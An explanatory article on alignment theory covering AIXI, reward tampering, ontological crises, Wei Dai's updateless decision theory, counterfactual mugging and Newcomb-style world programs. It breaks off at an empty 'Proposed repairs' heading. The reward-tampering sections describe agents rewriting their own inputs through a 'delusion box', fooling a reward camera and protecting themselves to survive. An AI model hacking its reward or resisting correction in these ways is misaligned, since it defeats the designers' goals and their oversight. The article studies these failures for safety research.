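# Specifying an AI's preferences over mathematical objects and physical universes, and the problem of faithful translation

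## Background: goals about the world, and models of it

An artificial agent chooses its actions by evaluating a mathematical description of the world, but its builders' goals are about the world itself. For example, the designer of a heating controller wants the bedroom to be warm when the occupants get up. The controller has only a thermometer reading, perhaps an equation for how fast the room loses heat, and a rule for scoring the results. If the thermometer hangs directly above the radiator, the controller can score perfectly while the rest of the room is cold.

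An engineer who notices this can move the thermometer. The problem is worse when an agent learns its own model of the whole world, in a form no engineer foresaw, and its goal concerns people's health instead of a temperature. In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that designers treat the universe as a program and give the AI preferences about how that program runs. The proposal depends on translating the designers' goals faithfully, so that the choice that best satisfies the encoded preferences also best satisfies what the designers want in the physical world. Dai called this translation a major open problem.

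### Utility and reward

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for the outcomes its designer prefers. When an agent is unsure which outcome an action will bring, it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the products. Suppose a heating controller's utility function assigns 10 to a warm bedroom at seven and 0 to a cold one, minus 1 for each hour of heating. Switching on at five gives a warm room with probability 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. Switching on at six gives a warm room with probability 0.6, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. The controller should therefore start at five, but this calculation depends on what "warm bedroom" stands for inside the machine.

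It could stand for something in the agent's own inputs. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, works this way. In each cycle it sends out an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ together with a reward $r$, and it maximises the rewards still to come. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole design into one line, which is easier to follow in two steps. The first step gives a weight to every possible history:

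$$W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_{1:m}$ is the series of actions the agent takes over a life of $m$ cycles, and $x_{1:m}$ is the series of observations and rewards it gets back. $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and $q$ is a program that might be the agent's environment. The sum collects every program that would have answered those actions with those observations and rewards, and a program of $\ell(q)$ bits adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$ to the weight. The second step picks the action for the present cycle $k$:

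$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,]\; W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before it picks the next. AIXI learns by dropping programs whose output contradicts what it has received.

No computer can carry this out exactly. At best, a program can approach AIXI's choices through successive guesses, with no way to confirm that it has reached them. AIXI defines behaviour that is ideal on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward across all computable environments under these weights, though other agents may do better in particular environments.

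### The universal prior

The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work and are called the universal prior. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes it as what a universal machine outputs when its input is a series of coin flips. The flips spell out a particular 10-bit program with probability $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024, and a particular 13-bit program with probability $2^{-13}$, or 1 in 8,192.

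Suppose only these two programs reproduce the outdoor temperatures recorded so far, and the 10-bit program predicts a cold night next while the 13-bit program predicts a mild one. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the agent gives the cold night a probability of 8/9. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite record, and the prior probability of a string of bits is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with that string.

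Program length depends on the machine. On another universal machine with different built-in instructions, the cold-night program might take 14 bits and the mild-night program 11, which would make the odds eight to one for the mild night. But a translating program of fixed length lets either machine run the other's programs, so the lengths on the two machines can differ by at most a constant, and for prediction, enough data will outweigh that difference.

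When an agent has to act, data may not correct for the choice of machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts results by Jan Leike, Hutter and Laurent Orseau that some choices of universal prior stop AIXI from ever converging on optimal behaviour. For example, a prior can put so much weight on worlds where any departure from a fixed routine is punished that AIXI never departs from it, as long as the routine yields tolerable reward. AIXI then never learns that the punishment would not have happened. The choice of machine matters even more when an agent is meant to care about universes that it cannot tell apart by observation, because no data can correct the weights.

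### Why a goal about inputs goes wrong

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what agents of AIXI's type would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compare two policies. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that it has such a box, let 1 be the highest possible reward per step, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because the agent can set its reward to 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. So the agent takes to the box, at the latest, once

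$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

A controller that earns a reward of 0.8 by actually heating would switch to tampering with its senses once it was about 83 per cent sure, and exploration can raise its confidence to that level or beyond. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a theorem. They conclude the same about an agent that seeks a particular sequence of observations and one that seeks to predict its inputs. Of the four designs they consider, only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has a reason to leave its senses alone.

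Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not hack its reward, because an agent that did so would soon die and collect little. Ring and Orseau partly answer this by arguing, from a simplified case, that when the environment can overwrite the agent's code, a reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. It would protect itself very well while continuing to delude itself.

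Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that even careful rewarding cannot teach an agent what the reward was for. Their simplest case appears in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number for how good the world is, and a camera passes the number to the agent as its reward. Every past reward matches both the number on the box and the number the camera read. To test which one determines its reward, the agent can slide a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward then matches the number on the paper. The agent now has good evidence that its reward is whatever number the camera reads, and no evidence that anyone meant something else.

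### Putting the goal in the world

An agent that tries to get high output from a scoring device has a motive to tamper with the device. Part of the problem disappears if the agent instead uses its current scoring function to evaluate the predicted outcome of each plan, because that function would presumably give a plan to tamper a low score. Demski and Garrabrant take this distinction from Daniel Dewey.

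Somebody must still write the function and decide what it takes as its argument. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI from reward to any continuous utility function on its history of actions and inputs. (Continuity rules out goals with no best plan, such as one that gives utility $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, so that waiting one more step is always better.) This allows a much wider class of goals, but the function is still defined on the agent's actions and inputs, not on things in the world such as a bedroom. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that histories can suffice in principle. If some fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the job, a function on histories can reward following that rule and nothing else. They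 add that, in practice, anyone able to write such a function could more easily program the behaviour directly.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) instead proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model's hidden state. Hibbard's test world has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. The agent observes $s$ and $v$, can overwrite its observations, and scores 1 whenever its output equals the hidden $r$. Since $r$ always takes the value $s$ had one step earlier, an agent that leaves its observations intact knows $r$ exactly. The rule that updates $s$ fails at random 1 per cent of the time, so an agent that overwrites its observations gradually loses track of $r$. The agent therefore has no reason to overwrite them.

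Hibbard acknowledges that he has to write the goal before the model exists, so he writes it as a description, "the environment variable that is not observed", which the agent must later match to something in the model. If the learned model has two hidden variables, or none, the description fails. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that match. That is plausible for a named person's street address but much less so for that person's happiness. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent may find and exploit states of its own model that the scoring function scores incorrectly.

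Moving the goal from inputs to states of the world is also not enough. Everitt and Hutter note in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that some utility functions on states endorse self-delusion. "The thermometer shows 21 degrees" is itself a fact about the world, so the goal also has to pick out the right fact.

### Programs, their runs and their ontologies

A world program is a program that stands for a possible universe and whose run includes the agent's own computation. A very small one might hold a single number $T$ for the temperature of a room. At each step it adds 2 if the heater is on and subtracts 1 if it is off, and the heater is on whenever $T$ is below 18. If $T$ starts at 15, it goes through the values 15, 17, 19, 18, 17. This sequence is the program's execution history, the record of everything that happens when it runs. A utility function can take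 the history as its argument and return, say, the number of steps at which $T$ was at least 18, which here is 2.

The designer could write this utility function because the program has a variable for temperature. A model's ontology is the set of kinds of things and states it uses to describe the world, and this model's ontology contains one temperature and one heater. A more accurate model of the same room might contain only molecules with positions and velocities, and then somebody has to specify which property of which molecules is the room's temperature. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at some temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

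De Blanc grants that AIXI avoids this problem. Its inputs stay the same whatever physics it comes to believe, so its goal never needs translating. He rejects this solution because reward is only a proxy for the changes people care about. A goal about inputs survives every change of theory, but it encourages the agent to seize control of those inputs. Defining the goal over the world instead makes it about what people care about, but the goal may stop referring to that when the theory changes.

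Someone can also have the right program without knowing what it will do. For example, they could have a program that simulates every molecule in the bedroom, along with its starting state, and still not know the temperature at midnight because nobody has run the program that far. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but has not computed is called logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory does not account for it because the theory assumes a reasoner who already knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

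The repair is difficult. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, and that the beliefs of an agent that only updates on each new proof may swing back and forth forever. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others published in 2016, sets a weaker standard. Roughly, it requires beliefs that can't be exploited by bets based on quickly computable consequences.

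### An agent inside its own model

In AIXI's formula, each program $q$ receives the agent's actions as input, like a video game receiving button presses. The heating program above takes no such input. The controller is one line of the program, so its actions are computed as part of the run. A real controller is a box on the wall whose own heat warms the air it measures, and the flat next door may have an identical one performing the same computation. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI dualistic and agents like the controller embedded.

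An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold an exact copy of it. The copy would have to include the agent in every detail, which would require a self-model as big as the whole agent, according to *Embedded World-Models* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began. How badly AIXI would fare as a physical machine is less settled than its critics tend to assume. Wyeth (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and found none. He and Hutter then derived some results that support that claim and some that count against it.

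### Four tasks

A designer who wants to turn a goal about the physical world into preferences over world programs has four things to do.

1. Choose the programs that may be our universe and give each a weight. The universal prior does this for every computable universe, at the cost of an arbitrary choice of machine.
2. Find the agent in each program. Some part of the run has to count as the agent's computation, including any copies, or there is no saying what would have gone differently had the agent chosen otherwise.
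3. Find the things people care about: the bedroom, and the people asleep in it. When the model has a form the designers did not foresee, this is the problem of ontology identification.
4. State what people want of those things. For a bedroom that takes a temperature and a price for fuel. For human lives in general nobody has such a statement.

AIXI weights every computable environment and doesn't need to locate itself in any of them, because its formula supplies its actions from outside. It also doesn't need a description of bedrooms or warmth, because a person who understands both can send it a reward. But this reliance on a reward signal means that a delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own inputs, can give AIXI high reward whether or not the bedroom is warm.

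## A decision problem written as a program: Wei Dai's proposal of 2009

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai started from an agent that, unlike AIXI, runs inside the world it is trying to influence. The agent has its own source code, $S$, and a string of bits, $X$, that records everything it remembers and perceives. It has to return another string, $Y$, as its decision.

The agent can't settle on a string by running $S$, because the question is what $S$ should be. Dai instead asks what would follow if $S$ returned $Y$ on input $X$, compared with some other string $Z$. The first consequences are purely mathematical. Any program that calls $S$, or contains and runs a logically equivalent copy of it, on input $X$ will get $Y$ back, and the rest of its run may differ from what would have followed from $Z$. So an agent that cares how certain programs run can influence them just by choosing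 its output.

The physical universe is, for Dai, one more program that calls $S$, so preferences about the universe become preferences about that program's execution history. The designer doesn't know which program our universe is, so $S$ carries a list $P_1, P_2, P_3, \dots$ of all the programs it cares about. It also carries a utility function that takes one execution history from each program, $\langle E_1, E_2, E_3, \dots\rangle$, and returns a single number. When an input $X$ arrives, the agent does the following:

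1. It takes each possible output $Y$ in turn and supposes that $S$ returns it on input $X$.
2. It assigns a probability to every combination of execution histories that might result. Dai leaves this job to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and doesn't specify how it works.
3. It uses these probabilities to calculate the expected utility of $Y$.
4. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

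The agent keeps a program on its list even when the agent's observations contradict it. This approach later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai's programs are the worlds. Academic decision theorists had also worked with programs, but as the options an agent chooses between, and they derived the possible states, outcomes and probabilities from those options.

### The first version, UDT1

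The formal statement of the first version, UDT1, comes from McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of inputs the agent might receive and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of outputs it might return. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of all combinations $E = \langle E_1, E_2, \dots\rangle$ of execution histories that the programs might have, as far as the agent or its designers know. The utility function $U$ assigns a real number to each $E$ in $\mathcal{E}$. The mathematical intuition is a function $M(X, Y, E)$, the probability that the programs would run as $E$ describes if the agent returned $Y$ on input $X$. For any fixed $X$ and $Y$, these probabilities add up to 1. On input $X$, the agent computes

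$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E \in \mathcal{E}} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E)$$

for every $Y$ in $\mathcal{Y}$ and returns the $Y$ for which the sum is largest.

Most of the difficulty is in $M$. Dai regarded the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder until someone found the right method. The meaning of $M$ is also puzzling. $S$ is a fixed program, so its output on input $X$ is already a mathematical fact, and for any other output the agent is asking what would follow from a false mathematical statement. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, which Dai wrote later, lists the definition of such conditionals among several problems that were still unsolved. By then Dai was unsure "whether UDT is even on the right track". *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, from November 2025, includes decision theory in a list of problems that Dai thinks may still need a clearer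 explanation for people outside the field.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example for UDT comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands one way, Omega asks for \$100. If it lands the other way, Omega pays \$10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the \$100. Omega now appears, explains all this, and says the coin landed the unlucky way.

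Paying at this point gains nothing. Before the toss, though, the expected gain was 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = \$4,950 for someone who would pay and zero for someone who would refuse.

Dai writes the problem as a short program. The AI starts with \$100, and Omega asks for the money on heads (in Nesov's version, on tails). Slightly condensed, the program looks like this:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
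    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The agent cares about two programs, `world("heads")` and `world("tails")`. Its utility function gives each a weight of 0.5 and counts the final balance in dollars. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent receives the input "heads". If it pays, the balance is 0 in the heads program and 10,100 in the tails program, so paying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050. If it refuses, the balance is 100 in both, so refusing is worth 100, and the agent therefore pays.

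An agent that updated on its input would refuse. On receiving "heads", it would set the probability of the tails program to zero and compare a balance of 0 with one of 100. For Dai's agent, the input only identifies which call to $S$ it is answering. The tails program keeps its weight, and its run depends on what $S$ returns for "heads", because the predictor computes that value.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Let $p$ be the probability that it is right, and assume that it is equally accurate about agents that pay and agents that refuse. Then the two choices are worth

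$$\text{pay: } \; 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5\,(100 + 10{,}000\,p) = 50 + 5{,}000\,p$$

$$\text{refuse: } \; 0.5 \times 100 + 0.5\,\bigl(100 + 10{,}000\,(1-p)\bigr) = 5{,}100 - 5{,}000\,p$$

These are equal when $10{,}000\,p = 5{,}050$, or $p = 0.505$. Paying is the better choice above this value, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. The designer wrote the 0.5 probability into the utility function, whereas $p$ is the mathematical intuition's estimate of what the `predict` function will return.

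A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* objected that it is just as easy to imagine a second being, No-mega, which gives \$10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. In Dai's framework, No-mega is another program on the list. If No-mega's program has weight $q$ and Omega's game has the remaining $1-q$, then a payer gains $4{,}950\,(1-q)$ and a refuser gains $10{,}000\,q$. Paying is better only if $q$ is below about 0.33. Most people would give No-mega much less weight than that after meeting Omega, but Dai's agent doesn't adjust its weights when Omega appears, so the designer has to choose sensible weights beforehand.

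The designer has good reason to want an agent that pays, because before any coin has landed, such an agent is worth 5,050 and one that refuses is worth 100. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, usually recommend refusing once the coin has landed but would recommend committing to pay if asked early enough. An AI built on either theory therefore has an incentive to rewrite its decision procedure, which is risky for anyone who has carefully encoded a goal in it.

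The agent still responds to evidence even though it keeps every program on the list. Dai shows this with an urn that contains five red and five white balls. A program draws the balls one by one, and before each draw it calls $S$ with the colours so far. $S$ returns a probability that the next ball is red, and the program scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to return the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. After two reds this is 3/8, which is also what ordinary updating gives. When the agent chooses its answer to the input "red, red", it can disregard any order that starts with a white ball, because that run never calls $S$ with that input and so the answer cannot affect it. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's answer on heads does affect the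 tails program, through the predictor.

### Choosing a whole mapping at once: UDT1.1

UDT1 chooses an output only for the input it has received. According to a comment on *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024), Dai had assumed that these separate choices would together produce the best overall rule, but then found an apparent counterexample. A simple case of the same kind appears on LessWrong. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers it a choice of \$10 or \$20. A simulation of the agent sees the opposite side of the coin and gets the same offer. If the two answers differ, the agent gets nothing.

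The best outcome is for both the agent and the simulation to take \$20. But suppose the agent's mathematical intuition assigns probability $r$ to the simulation answering "\$20", whatever the agent answers. Then \$20 is worth $20r$ and \$10 is worth $10(1-r)$, so the agent takes \$10 whenever $r$ is below one third. The simulation reasons in the same way and also takes \$10, which confirms the low value of $r$. A better mathematical intuition would treat the two answers as likely to match, but the definition of UDT1 does not require this.

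Dai's revision, UDT1.1, evaluates whole input-output mappings. McAllister writes $\mathcal{I}$ for the set of mappings $f$ from inputs to outputs that the agent might be implementing. The mathematical intuition becomes $M(f, E)$, the probability that the programs run as $E$ describes if the agent implements $f$. The agent computes

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E \in \mathcal{E}} M(f, E)\, U(E), \qquad f^{*} = \arg\max_{f \in \mathcal{I}} EU(f)$$

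and on input $X$ it returns $f^{*}(X)$. It can do the whole calculation before it receives any input and then simply look up the answer. In the coin example there are four mappings. Always answering "\$10" is worth 10, always answering "\$20" is worth 20, and the two mixed mappings are worth 0, so the agent answers "\$20" on both sides.

The number of mappings grows extremely fast with the number of choices. An agent that makes five yes-or-no choices, with one bit of new information between each choice and the next, can find itself in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 different situations, so there are $2^{31}$ mappings, or about two billion. With ten choices there are $2^{1023}$, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* also objects that UDT1.1 needs an enormous amount of information about its environment before it starts and doesn't explain where this information comes from. In Dai's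 proposal, the designers have to supply much of it, through the list of programs and the utility function.

### Preferences across several programs

The utility function in counterfactual mugging has a convenient form. Dai points out that if the designers' preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, they split into a probability for each program and a utility function within it:

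$$U(E_1, E_2, \dots) = \sum_i p_i\, u_i(E_i)$$

Suppose the designers care only about the number of chocolate bars in two worlds, $P_1$ and $P_2$. Utility splits in this way, with equal weights, if it is the total number of bars in both worlds, but not if it is the number in $P_1$ multiplied by the number in $P_2$.

Two gambles show the difference. In the first, both worlds get three bars or both get one, with equal probability. In the second, one world gets three bars and the other gets one, and each world is equally likely to get the three. Each world on its own therefore has an equal chance of three bars or one in both gambles. The expected total is also the same, 4 bars, so an agent that adds is indifferent. But the expected product is (9 + 1)/2 = 5 in the first gamble and 3 in the second, so an agent that multiplies prefers the first.

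No utility function of the split form can distinguish these gambles, because its expected value depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes in each program taken separately. Conversely, if there are two programs and an agent is indifferent in every such case, its utility function splits. Gambles of the first kind arise naturally from logical uncertainty. For example, if the chocolate in both worlds depends on whether some distant digit of π is odd, either both worlds turn out well or both turn out badly.

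An agent that multiplies has no definite probability for $P_1$, since no pair of weights reproduces its choices. Even when the utility function splits, the weights are not unique. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, with every bar worth 1, lead to the same choices as weights of 0.75 and 0.25, with a bar worth 2/3 in the first world and 2 in the second. So a weight can express a belief about which program is real, or how much the designers care about what happens in it. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* raises the related worry that UDT turns disagreements about what to infer from one's own existence into differences in preference, and that it is unclear where those preferences are supposed to come from.

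### What a faithful translation requires

So far, we have taken the utility function as given. The problem of faithful translation is how to derive that function and the list of programs from what the designers want. Dai called this "a second major open problem", after logical uncertainty.

Dai doesn't give an exact condition for faithfulness. The following one is not Dai's and is stricter than anything in the 2009 proposal. Assume that the mathematical intuition makes no mistakes, so that any failure is a failure of translation. Let $V(f)$ be the expected value, by the designers' own standards, of the physical world if the machine implements the mapping $f$. The translation is faithful for a set of mappings $\mathcal{I}$ if

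$$\arg\max_{f \in \mathcal{I}} EU(f) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_{f \in \mathcal{I}} V(f).$$

The condition requires that every mapping that is best by the encoded preferences also be among the best for the physical world. The two rankings may disagree about the other mappings. A utility function that gives every history the same number makes all mappings tie for best, so it fails the condition unless the designers are equally indifferent.

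A one-word mistake in the mugging program is enough to break the condition. Suppose that in the physical world Omega works as before, but the designer writes `predict(S, "tails")` where the program should have `predict(S, "heads")`. There are four possible mappings:

| Answer on "heads" | Answer on "tails" | Value by the faulty program | Value in the physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | pay | 5,050 | 5,050 |
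| pay | refuse | 50 | 5,050 |
| refuse | pay | 5,100 | 100 |
| refuse | refuse | 100 | 100 |

Under the faulty program, the agent's best plan is to refuse on heads, which saves \$100, and to answer "pay" on tails, when nobody is asking for money. The agent makes no reasoning error in following this plan, but in the physical world Omega predicts that it would refuse on heads and so pays nothing on tails. The designers get 100 when they could have had 5,050.

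The faulty program would still be a faithful translation for a simpler agent that gives the same answer to every input. That agent can choose only between the first and last rows, and it would correctly pay. The mistake does harm only when the agent can tell the two inputs apart, so a translation that works well in tests on a limited agent can fail when a more capable agent uses it.

A designer who is unsure which program is right can put both on the list. If the faulty program has weight $w$ and the correct one has weight $1-w$, always paying is worth 5,050. Refusing on heads and answering "pay" on tails is worth $100 + 5{,}000\,w$. Always paying is better as long as $w$ is below 0.99, so the correct program needs only slightly more than 1 per cent of the weight. Hedging works well here because paying unnecessarily costs little and refusing wrongly costs a lot. The correct program must still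 be on the list, because nothing the agent observes will add a program that the designers left out.

The utility function can also be wrong even if the program is right. Suppose Omega pays its \$10,000 in banknotes that no shop or bank will accept. The program tracks the balance correctly, but the designers wanted money they could spend. For them, an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50 and one that refuses is worth 100. The agent pays anyway, because it counts the banknotes at face value.

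Some human preferences may not fit into Dai's framework. People often want things for themselves, such as "I want to be warm", and philosophers call such preferences indexical because they depend on who has them. A utility function on execution histories can refer to the occupant of the second-floor bedroom, but it has no term for "me". If a program contains two people with identical memories and experiences, each may want to be the one with the warm bedroom, though both would describe themselves in the same words. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* acknowledges that UDT just assumes the agent has no such preferences, even though humans apparently do.

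The condition also assumes that $V$ exists. One of the first commenters on *Towards a New Decision Theory* compared an AI without the right preferences to engineering software that has the correct laws of mechanics but a random building plan. It would solve the wrong problem very well. An engineer can type in the correct plan, but people cannot fully state the preferences they act on every day, so, in the commenter's view, programmers can't enter them by hand.

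## Newcomb's problem as a program that never names the agent

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging calls $S$ by name, so a reader can see where the agent's choice enters. A program for the physical universe would have no such call. It would contain particles or fields, and somewhere among them a computer that behaves like $S$. To influence this program on purpose, an agent must first work out which parts of the run depend on its own output.

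The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only the second. The first contains \$1,000. The second contains \$1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, writes this as a program in which 1 means taking only the second box and 2 means taking both:

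```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The program has no inputs and returns a single number, the utility. The agent can read its own source code and that of `world()`. The simplest way to compare its two options is to replace both calls to `agent()` with 1 and run the program, which gives 1,000,000, then replace them with 2, which gives 1,000. This works whenever the agent can find every call.

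Slepnev's agent instead searches all proofs up to some maximum length for statements of the form "`agent() == A` implies `world() == U`". It then returns the `A` that goes with the largest `U` it has found. Here it finds that returning 1 implies 1,000,000 and returning 2 implies 1,000, so it returns 1.

Since the agent returns 1, the premise "`agent() == 2`" is false, and in logic a false premise implies everything. The statement "`agent() == 2` implies `world() == 5000000`" is therefore true. But the agent can't prove it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. If the agent did prove it, 5,000,000 would be the largest number on its list, so the agent would return 2 and the program would return 1,000, making the proved statement false.

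An outsider who trusts the agent's proof system can use this argument to show that the agent returns 1, but the agent itself can't. The argument assumes that the proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So the agent can't rule out either action, even though it has its complete source code.

### Removing the agent's name

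Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, changes one call:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor, `agent2()`, returns the same number as `agent()` but may have completely different code. An agent that looks for its own name finds only the call in the last line. It then treats the contents of the second box as fixed, so taking both boxes seems to add \$1,000. It takes both and gets \$1,000 instead of \$1,000,000. A proof-searching agent can prove that the two functions return the same number, and the rest of the argument is the same as before.

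Nesov concludes that designers shouldn't specify how the outcome depends on the agent. If they write the choice as an input, as in `world3(action)`, they draw attention to that one dependence and away from the predictor. They should instead include the agent's code in the program without marking where it is, and let the agent infer every dependence itself. Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent's influence could enter anywhere.

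A comment on Slepnev's post replaces the last call to the agent with `agent1()`, another program that returns the same number, while the agent knows its own code only as `agent3()`. The world program no longer contains the agent, but an agent that can prove that all three programs return the same number will choose as before. A preference is then a fixed program that computes a number. More generally, it can be a logical theory, a set of axioms that defines the number without giving a procedure for computing it.

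The agent's choice can depend on how its preference defines the number. If the agent takes one box, `world2()` returns 1,000,000, and so does the one-line program `return 1000000`. But given the one-line program, the agent would prove that both actions lead to a million. It would then have no reason to prefer one box and might take both, which earns \$1,000 in the original problem. So a designer who simplifies a world program and checks only that its output stays the same can delete everything the agent was supposed to influence.

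### Copies, near copies and partial copies

Looking for identical code is a poor way to find copies. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against a program that does the same thing but is formatted differently. FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

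Two FairBots do cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. Let $P$ be "both cooperate". If $P$ is provable, both FairBots find the proof and cooperate, so $P$ is true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove $P$, and both cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for programs with limited time and memory, so two identical FairBots with limited proof searches cooperate once the limit is high enough.

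Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that proof search removes the need for a separate method of locating the agent, because proving what follows from the agent's choice already involves finding its copies. But they describe an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. In their version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. Yet it can't prove that cooperating yields 2, or any other definite number, so a pure proof search gives it no basis for choosing.

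It needs probabilities, and a rule for how strongly the opponent's choice correlates with its own. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that control should fall off sharply as the correlation weakens, but they don't know how this would work. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers a partial answer. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else and treat each choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Programs for similar agents compress well together, so a universe that contains such agents has a shorter description and gets more weight from the universal prior, without the designer having to list the copies.

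A predictor may also copy only part of an agent. Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, imagines Omicron, who can tell whether a person will take one box but not what that person would draw. In Soares's view, it is the person's procedure for simple decisions that influences Omicron's prediction, and the whole person is "wrapped around" that procedure. An agent that looked only for copies of its complete code would overlook its influence on Omicron's prediction.

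### Choosing five dollars over ten

Löb's theorem can also make a proof-searching agent choose badly. Suppose an agent can take \$5 or \$10, and the world program returns the amount the agent takes. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for a proof that taking \$5 leads to some amount $x$ and taking \$10 leads to some smaller amount $y$. If it finds one, it takes \$5. Otherwise it takes \$10, which seems a safe default.

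Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes \$5 it gets 5, and if it takes \$10 it gets 0". If $P$ were provable, the agent would find the proof and take \$5. The first half of $P$ would then be true, and so would the second half, because its premise would be false. We can formalize this reasoning in the proof system, so the system proves that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, it also proves $P$. Given enough time, the agent finds this proof and takes \$5.

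The agent in Slepnev's 2010 post avoids the trap here because it keeps searching after the first comparison and also finds a proof that taking \$10 leads to 10, the largest number on its list. This works only if that proof is short enough to find. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) adds a long calculation to the branch of the world program that returns 10. The proof about taking \$10 then has to work through the calculation, but the misleading proof can leave it out and stays about the same length. An agent that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs may then take \$5.

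In the same post, Slepnev builds an agent that receives a proof from another program, checks that it is valid, and acts on it. The other program can supply a valid proof that makes the agent take \$5, so checking proofs for errors does not protect the agent.

### Proposed repairs

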